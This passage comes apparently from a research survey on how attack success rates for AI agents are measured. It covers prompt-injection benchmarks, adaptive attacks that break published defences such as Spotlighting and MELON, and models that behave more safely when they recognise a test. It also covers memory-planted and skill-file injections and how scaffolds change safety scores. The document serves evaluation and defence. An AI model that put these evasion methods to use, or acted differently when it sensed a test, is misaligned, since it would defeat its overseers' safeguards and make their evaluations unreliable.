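Asking the same questions in open-ended form rather than as multiple choice can also shift a safety score by 5 to 20 points, according to work by Gringras (2026) that Karamchandani and colleagues cite.

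### Agents too weak to do harm

Debenedetti and colleagues only suspected that some ASRs were low because the agents were weak. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect directly in agents that browse the web. The agents worked on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker could post only what an ordinary user could. Depending on the set-up, agents started to follow the injected instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, but attackers reached their goal in only 0% to 17%. The abstract of the paper's conference version calls this "security by incompetence". The models tested are now old, and an agent protected only by its incompetence could lose that protection when its model is upgraded.

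Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated inability from good judgement in agents that operate a smartphone. They collected 700 moments at which the agent's next action could be harmful. In one, the user wants to download a song and a prompt for a paid subscription appears. The agent can stop and ask the user, which is safe, or subscribe, which is unsafe. It can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which is harmless but shows no judgement.

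By the usual measure, AutoGLM 9B looked slightly safer than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with unsafe actions in 9.5% of cases against 10.4%. But AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5%, while Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0%. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots in a subset of 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions across the agents they tested fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because agents that could no longer see the screen mostly failed to act.

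This was a test of risky decisions in Chinese Android apps, but the same ambiguity affects attack suites. In Wang and colleagues' InjecAgent runs, Llama-3.1-8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the injection in 32% of those. Counting every invalid output as safe raises its robustness to 74%, while counting every one as a successful attack lowers it to 12%. AgentHarm's score has a related problem, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that declines.

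More capable agents can therefore look less safe. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that act in the physical world, tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. The overall attack success rate (ASR) rose from 72.22% at low effort to 94.29% at high effort, and the model never refused. The extra effort seems to have helped it finish harmful tasks. Injections were an exception, with an ASR between about 82% and 91% in all five settings tested.

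Limited capability doesn't explain every low attack success rate (ASR). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. ASRs ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability. When Tang and colleagues excluded cases in which a phone agent did nothing relevant, the agent's share of safe choices was only weakly related to its skill at ordinary tasks.

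*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) partly corrects for this by calculating ASR only over runs in which the agent also completed the user's task. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks and completes the user's task in 40 of those runs. The attack succeeds in 12 of the 40 and in 3 of the other 60 (invented numbers). The ordinary ASR is 15%, but it is 30% among the runs in which the agent was clearly functioning. However, this method discards runs in which the attack succeeded and also kept the agent from completing the user's task.

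A more direct check is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection. AgentDojo includes such runs. If an agent can't forward a security code when its own user asks, its failure to forward one to an attacker is no evidence of robustness.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also resist an attack in a benchmark because it recognises the benchmark. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can tell evaluations from interactions that resemble real use, as Karamchandani and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the question to 37 open models from seven families. It separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it, and only a change in behaviour would distort a score.

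If a model is more careful when it notices a test, its benchmark score will be too favourable. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the cases in a suite as tests, and attacks succeed 1% of the time in those cases and 10% of the time in the rest (invented numbers). The measured ASR would be 4.6%. In deployment, where nothing suggests a test, the same attacks would succeed 10% of the time.

A model may not need to have seen a benchmark to score better on it. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that describe how researchers design safety evaluations. The models then did better on safety benchmarks, although the documents didn't explicitly mention benchmarking.

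Attack suites contain many possible clues that a model is being tested, such as an inbox full of dummy data or a tool called DNSPoisoning. The renaming results could mean that the models recognised a test from the alarming names or, more simply, that they recognised danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Neither fits GPT-5-mini's behaviour on MCPTox very well, since harmless names of the same length and form produced most of the effect.

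An evaluator can test whether recognition affects a particular score by running the same attack in two settings that differ only in how much they look like a test. A lower ASR in the more test-like setting would mean that the published figure overstates the model's robustness. Equal rates would be reassuring only if the less test-like setting passed for ordinary use, which the evaluator would have to check separately.

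## Known attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed suite measures average resistance to existing attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Even an accurate result on the suite can therefore be a poor predictor of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Let p(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a particular system. A suite of n attacks estimates the average:

(p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)) ÷ n

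The attacker wants the largest p(a) among all the attacks they could write with the time and money they have. Suppose 495 of a suite's 500 attacks never work and the other 5 always do (invented numbers). The ASR is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those 5 will succeed every time. The suite also can't include attacks that nobody has written yet, and some of those may be better.

In the public competition where 464 people attacked 13 models, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts. But according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attackers succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 8.5%, and attackers succeeded against it at least once in all 37 scenarios.

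To estimate the worst case, evaluators need adaptive attacks, revised to suit the defence.

### The lesson from image classifiers

In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers published defences against adversarial examples at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among those who broke such defences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks computed in advance gave little protection against new ones. Computing fresh attacks against the classifier throughout training gave meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack used.

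Attacks on image classifiers were fairly easy to automate, and algorithms that needed little computation found them more reliably than people could. Text is harder to search, because it is made of separate tokens and a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known automated method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Many evaluators of language models have instead reused old attacks or run generic automated ones with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this state of research worse than that on image classifiers a decade ago.

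### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of these defences add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group uses a separate filter to check the model's inputs or outputs, and the rest rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

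The researchers used four families of attack. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and its weights change according to how well the attacks score. In the search method, a language model rewrites earlier attacks using comments and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model, for up to 800 queries. People wrote the fourth family of attacks, in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

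Here are five of the defences against prompt injection. The static attacks come from AgentDojo and the adaptive ones from the search method.

| Defence | How it works | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart and ignore any instructions in it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
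| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% |

The PIGuard and MELON rates are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning was just as effective against two jailbreak defences, with ASRs of 98% and 100%. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a scoring fault.

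The static rates also depend heavily on the underlying model, as these results on 80 AgentDojo cases show:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (a filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
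| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A company that tested PromptGuard on this model with the static attack would get a perfect score, but it would get the same score with no filter. The search succeeded in 75% of cases whether or not PromptGuard was used.

PIGuard did better than the other defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the agent's benign utility from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance may come from blocking ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this modest advantage if tuned to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

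These tests are arguably unfair to the defences. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter, the search could see the filter's confidence score, which few real attackers could. It is standard in computer security to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, but that knowledge does make a difference. Secrecy helped MELON somewhat but didn't make it secure. On an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, the search had an ASR of 76% against MELON without being told about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

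Nasr and colleagues didn't study defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the attacks they had chosen could not succeed against such designs.

### People against automated search

Of the 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, people broke 100% and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours people because a scenario counted as broken if any of up to about 500 participants broke it, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

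These results also show that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. In one scenario, only 0.4% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded at the model's low reasoning setting. A company that looked only at that rate might think its agent was safe, even though people had already found attacks that worked.

For now, when an automated search fails to break a system, that is weaker evidence of robustness than when many skilled people fail. Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) recommend that companies keep using human attackers and tell them the details of any defence. They also suggest that researchers who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, since they know best where it is weak.

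### New attacks that nobody adapted

An unfamiliar attack can get past a defence even if nobody has adapted the attack to it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails, which are models that label prompts as harmful or harmless to protect another model. He used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

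Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, more than any other guardrail tested, but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored lower on the public prompts (56.2%) but higher on the new ones (49.7%), so anyone choosing between the two by public score would have picked the one that did worse on new prompts.

For some other guardrails, much of the apparent drop comes from the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. The study's totals imply that 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it lets most prompts through, so it scores higher on sets with more harmless prompts. The same totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear drop. The difference in harmless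 prompts doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which was right about 91% of the time on both harmless and harmful public prompts.

It is less clear why Qwen3Guard did so badly on the new prompts. It may have seen the public prompts in training, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also subtler than most of the public ones, and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to work. A fairer test of novelty would compare old and new prompts that are equally subtle.

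### What attackers learn between attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of earlier attempts. In their benchmark, a language model writes an attack, reads the defending model's reply and the scorer's feedback, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defender sees each attack in a new session and remembers nothing of the earlier ones. In one of the 21 scenarios, the attacker tries to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. In another, it tries to get a reviewing assistant to accept a paper.

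The researchers used three models as both attackers and defenders, for a total of 945 contests:

| Defending model | ASR in round 1 | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same recorded contests, so the attackers, defenders and tasks are identical. In their ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The gap between the columns might be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers revised their scenarios partly to let attacks succeed over several rounds.

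An attacker with 15 attempts would do better than one with a single attempt even without learning anything. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts but hid the results of the earlier ones. These attackers succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 for attackers who could see those results. The test covered only three scenarios, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

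Measured robustness also depends on which model writes the attacks. Against Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 2.9% when GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and 14.3% when Opus 4.6 attacked itself. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 would have made the same system look much more robust. For each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker, although they also had three times as many contests in which to find them.

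The averages also hide some serious weaknesses. When the researchers ran more contests on selected scenarios, they got these results:

| Defending model | Password revealed | Paper accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate across all 21 scenarios, but it revealed the password in half of these contests. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can look for the tasks where that model is weakest.

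These defenders kept no record of earlier attempts, so they couldn't detect repeated attacks. A deployed system might keep one. In a separate test on three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender kept the earlier conversation. Also giving the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation didn't help it, and the rate was 14.8%. A product's resistance to repeated attacks may therefore depend on whether an attacker can open a new session.

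### How attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that every attempt fails. If p is 1% and k is 100, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 63%. The same formula gives these results for other values:

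| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A customer of the invented household-goods company could make 100 attempts by sending 100 e-mails. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success (the ASR on the company's website), the chance of at least one fraudulent refund would be about 87%.

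In practice, attempts are seldom independent, so the formula's figure can be too high or too low. It is too high when some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that attacks never work on 90% of a company's tasks and work 10% of the time on the rest (invented numbers). The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only about a 10% chance of success, because the task is probably one where attacks never work. An attacker who repeats the same text may also keep getting the same refusal.

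The rates Schneier reported for GPT-5.6 Sol seem to follow this pattern. At 3.1% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the reported rate was 20.0%.

The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns. It assumes that p is constant, but an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment. But the search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that several separate searches would use the remaining queries better than one long search.

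The defender can also change the attacker's chance of success, for instance by blocking an account after several suspicious messages. For these reasons, measuring the success rate over many adaptive attempts is better than calculating it from the rate for a single attempt, although the evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow.

### Why failures tell us more than passes

An attack that works on one system often works on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Across 22 models and 44 scenarios, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. Zou and colleagues count over 60,000 successes, only about 3% of attempts, but every model failed repeatedly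 on all the behaviours the attackers targeted.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Zou and colleagues found that attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer. Some attacks needed only minimal changes to work in several scenarios.

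Attacks that broke the most robust model tended to work on weaker models, but attacks that broke a weaker model rarely worked on the most robust ones. In the later competition with 464 participants, attackers found 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. When the researchers reran those attacks on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked on each. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that transfer rates may be inflated because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and try it on others during the competition.

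Suppose a company tested Opus 4.5 on the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL. It would correctly report an ASR of 0% for that model and those attacks. If it then used the result to vouch for a product built on one of the more vulnerable models, it would be badly wrong, because at least a quarter of the same attacks would work. But if it found an attack that broke Opus 4.5, it would have good reason to worry about the other models too.

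The same asymmetry holds for a single system. A claim that no practical attack works is false as soon as one does, while each failed attack rules out very little. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a determined attacker could break a certain agent. A fixed suite would miss such a weakness 70% of the time, and an agent without the weakness would always pass (the numbers are invented). If the agent passes, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

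(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 74%

The pass lowered the assessor's estimate by only 6 points. If an attack in the suite had succeeded, the estimate would have risen to 100%. A pass would be more informative if the suite missed fewer weaknesses. If it missed only 10% of them, a pass would lower the estimate to about 29%.

A successful attack on another system is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a successful attack on one's own. When Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests, the attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model each had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A company that learns of a successful attack elsewhere should therefore try it on its own system before concluding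 that the system is vulnerable.

### What static tests are still good for

Many attackers don't adapt. They copy an attack from the internet, send it to as many systems as they can and move on if it fails. Nasr and colleagues expect that even in competitions with prizes, most submissions come from people who are inexperienced or who send the same thing repeatedly. They also grant that filters are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, though a determined attacker can get past them.

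For a company that mostly faces attackers of this kind, a static ASR may be a reasonable estimate of how often they will succeed, as long as the suite contains the attacks now in circulation. Old attacks can still be useful for testing new models, as ART's results on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Zou and colleagues intend to keep ART private and refresh it through further competitions, so that developers can't train their models on it.

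However, attackers no longer need much skill to adapt. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the attacker was a general-purpose language model that anyone could pay to use. Half of Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting took 14 queries or fewer. And once one skilled person publishes a working attack, unskilled people can copy it. A static result is therefore most useful as an estimate of how well a system resists attacks already known when it was tested.

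## The same model in a different system

A company that cites somebody else's test can often add that its own product uses the same model. If robustness were mostly a property of the model, this would be a good reason to trust the published figure. But the product may differ from the tested system in many other ways, and most of these can move the risk in either direction:

| Difference | How it can raise the risk | How it can lower the risk |
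|---|---|---|
| Entry channels | Attackers can use a channel that the suite left out, such as attachments | The product may lack the channel that the suite's attacks used |
| Tools and permissions | An agent that can issue refunds can issue fraudulent ones | An agent with no way to send messages can't e-mail data to an attacker |
| Memory | Text from one session can influence a later one | An agent that saves only short summaries may leave the attack out of them |
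| Division of work among agents | One agent can pass an attack on to another that has more permissions | An agent that only summarises documents can remove an attack before a more powerful agent reads the summary |
| Model version | A more capable version may complete attacks that the old one bungled | Newer training may make the model better at ignoring injections |
| Human approval | A developer may give the agent more permissions because somebody is supposed to check its work | A person can refuse a harmful action before the agent takes it |

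The size of each effect depends on details. Suppose that 17% of attacks get the household-goods company's agent to request a fraudulent refund, and that an employee must approve every refund (all the numbers here are invented). If she rejects 90% of the fraudulent requests, 1.7% of attacks succeed. If she has to review several hundred requests a day and catches only half of the fraudulent ones, 8.5% succeed.

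### One set of questions in four configurations

To test most cleanly whether a model's behaviour carries over, researchers can keep the model and the questions fixed and change only the scaffold. Gringras (2026) did this with six models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The version of 1 October 2026 analyses 60,112 answers to questions from four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). An earlier version scored refusals by searching for keywords, while the current one uses a language model as judge. Gringras reports that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings.

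The models answered in four configurations:

- **Direct use:** the model receives the question and answers it in one call.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, which here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines their answers.

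These are the shares of safe answers across all models and benchmarks, with changes in percentage points:

| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat average differences of less than 2 points as too small to matter. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within that margin, but map-reduce exceeded it, with about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

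### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. In map-reduce, each worker receives only its own sub-question, while the final call receives the whole question again. Gringras logged the input to each call for 150 questions, 75 of which contained answer options. The options reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers.

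The final call therefore had to choose an option using answers from workers that had not received the options. For example, a question might ask which of four statements about lightning is true. If a worker receives only the sub-question "What do people say about lightning?", it may report a popular myth, and the final call may then choose the option that repeats it.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table shows how many answers were safe:

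| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options seem to explain much of the damage, but the same change also added an instruction to the workers' prompts to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

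Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. When five models reasoned step by step without splitting the question, their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered their accuracy by between 5.5 and 30 points.

A scaffold's name is also a poor guide to its effect. The software framework LangChain has its own version of map-reduce, in which the workers do receive the original question. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's version lowered the score by 4 points and Gringras's lowered it by 28.

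### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

After these results, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

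The scoring changed along with the format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model graded the open-ended answers. Some of each difference may therefore come from the grader.

Gringras suggests two reasons why the format itself could matter, but did not test either. A multiple-choice question about a user's opinion shows the model the flattering answer, whereas an open-ended question requires the model to write its own answer. On truthfulness questions, the wrong options are often common misconceptions, so removing them might make the model less likely to give a false answer.

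The format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five in multiple-choice form, scoring 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score by 19.3 points. It turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, but that change alone doesn't seem to explain the loss, because open-ended truthfulness questions had higher scores in the format test. One difference is that the judge in the format test graded the open-ended answer itself, while map-reduce still had to end with a choice among the original options. The experiments don't show how much of the loss came from that last step.

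### Opposite effects on two models

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but two models changed much more. Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 38 points in direct use but by less than 3 in map-reduce. Someone who chose Opus 4.6 over Llama 4 for its lower sycophancy would have lost nearly all of that advantage by using it in this scaffold.

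Gringras looked for a cause afterwards and found a possible one. Each question describes a user with certain opinions or values, and a model may copy these into the sub-questions it writes for its workers. Opus 4.6 did so for 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. When Opus 4.6 copied them, 18.7% of its answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% the rest of the time. This is a correlation, and questions that lead to such copying may also be harder in other ways.

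Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The 0.5% reflects the scaffolds' average effects, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a scaffold can still matter for a particular model. A company deploys one model in one scaffold, so it needs the figure for that combination.

These results don't measure resistance to attack, because nobody in the experiment was trying to hijack the models. The ReAct scaffold's tools also gave it no access to outside text, so an attacker would have had no way to reach the model. The scaffold's near-zero effect therefore doesn't show that an agent with e-mail and a browser is as safe as the bare model. Gringras also built the evaluation software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although map-reduce still caused a 5.6-point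 drop when he left that model out.

A scaffold determines which text reaches each model call, and this is the finding most likely to apply to attacks. A scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a warning about untrusted documents, or drop the attack itself.

### One model in three agents

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, tested injections against personal assistants that have access to a user's files, e-mail and code. The benchmark has 120 cases in five professional settings, such as a law office and a finance department. In each case, the attacker controls text in exactly one channel: a skill file (which tells the agent how to do a certain job), an e-mail that appears to come from a trusted sender, or a web page. The attack comes late in a 64-turn conversation, after the agent has done much ordinary work.

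The researchers ran five models in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and then tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other agents. Nanobot is a lightweight alternative, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with restrictions on network and file access. Sonnet 4.6 had these attack success rates:

| Agent | Skill files | E-mail | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
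| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and agent together. They point out that the overall rate varies by 8.6 points and that e-mail replaces skill files as the most dangerous channel in Nanobot.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The design implies 40 cases per channel, but a rate of 33.3% would then be impossible, because 13 successes would give 32.5% and 14 would give 35.0%. The rates for NemoClaw and Nanobot all fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. If that is the true number, the reversal in Nanobot is a difference of three successes, with 15 by e-mail and 12 by skill file. If the runs in OpenClaw and Nanobot are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 8.6-point gap would run from about −6 to +23 points. The agents may differ,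 but chance could account for the gap.

There is better evidence that the channel matters. In OpenClaw, all five models were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. For GPT-5.1, the rates were 90.0% for skill files, 75.0% for e-mail and 60.0% for web pages. A product that loads skill files from strangers therefore carries a different risk from one that only browses, even if both use the same model.

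The rate also depended on the model. The five models ranked in the same order on every channel, from Sonnet 4.6 with the lowest rate to GPT-5.1 with the highest. A company that picked Sonnet 4.6 for its e-mail results would also have had the model with the lowest rate on web pages, but it would have misjudged what that rate was.

Attack success also depends on the harm the attacker wants. In OpenClaw, attackers got Sonnet 4.6 to leak data in 65% of the cases with that goal, but never got it to forward credentials or take a destructive action. The model's overall attack success rate therefore depends on the mix of harmful actions in the benchmark, and a product's tools and permissions determine which of those actions are possible.

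The contents of the workspace can also change the result. Across eight cases, Wei and colleagues planted 40 pieces of secret data and named the user's coworkers in the files, so that the sender of the malicious e-mail matched a known person. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40. When the files gave only job titles, it leaked 19, although the malicious instructions were the same. The test was small, but most companies have their employees' names in their files.

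### Defences that cover a different channel

A defence can also fail when its surroundings change. In the experiments in which DeepSeek resisted every attack through memory and obeyed every attack through a tool's output, Wang also tested three defences, first separately and then all together:

| Defence | What it does | What it misses, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filter | Scans text for suspicious keywords when the agent saves it | Text already in memory before the session starts |
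| Injection detector | Uses a second model to check the agent's outgoing queries | Text that comes back in the results |
| Spotlighting | Marks documents as untrusted | Text that arrives in a tool's output |

All three defences failed in two scenarios. In one, the attack arrived in a tool's output. In the other, one agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, which a second agent then read. Every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded in both scenarios, whether one defence was on or all three. The attacks were undisguised, and nobody had adapted them to the defences. Nasr and colleagues had to search hard for attacks that got past published defences, but here the attacker only had to use a channel that the defences didn't cover.

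Wang's explanation fits the injection detector well. It is less convincing for spotlighting, because Wang elsewhere describes the same defence as marking tool results, where the attack was. The memory filter could also have caught the attack in the scenario with two agents, since the first agent saved the poisoned summary to memory. In these cases the defence may have covered the right channel but not worked. The evidence is also thin, because only 80 attack runs had any defence on.

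The two-agent scenario shows that dividing up the work can help or hurt robustness. When the first agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack reached the saved summary in 0 of 40 runs, so the second agent never encountered it. The attack reached the summary in every run with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek as the first agent, and in 3 of 20 runs with GPT-5-mini. A vulnerable model could therefore look robust in a system where a stronger model reads everything first, and lose that protection if a company replaced the stronger model with a cheaper one.

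### Attacks planted in memory

In *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong (2026) tested six defences against an attack that works through an agent's memory. In the first of four sessions, the agent finds a document that looks like a company compliance rule and saves the rule to memory. Two harmless sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft an e-mail. The attack succeeds if the agent sends information to the attacker.

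Each rate comes from 360 runs, 40 for each of nine open models:

| Defence | Where it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% |
| Two input filters | The user's request | 88.9% each |
| Two document filters | Documents that the agent retrieves | 88.9% each |
| Added security rules | The agent's standing instructions | 77.8% |
| No recall tool | The agent's access to its stored notes | 11.1% |

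The input filters failed because they checked only what the user typed, and the malicious text was in a document. The document filters received that document in every run but never removed it. However, one had learned from only 60 examples, and the other was a very small language model that gave no reasons for its verdicts, so their failure doesn't show that a better document filter would fail too.

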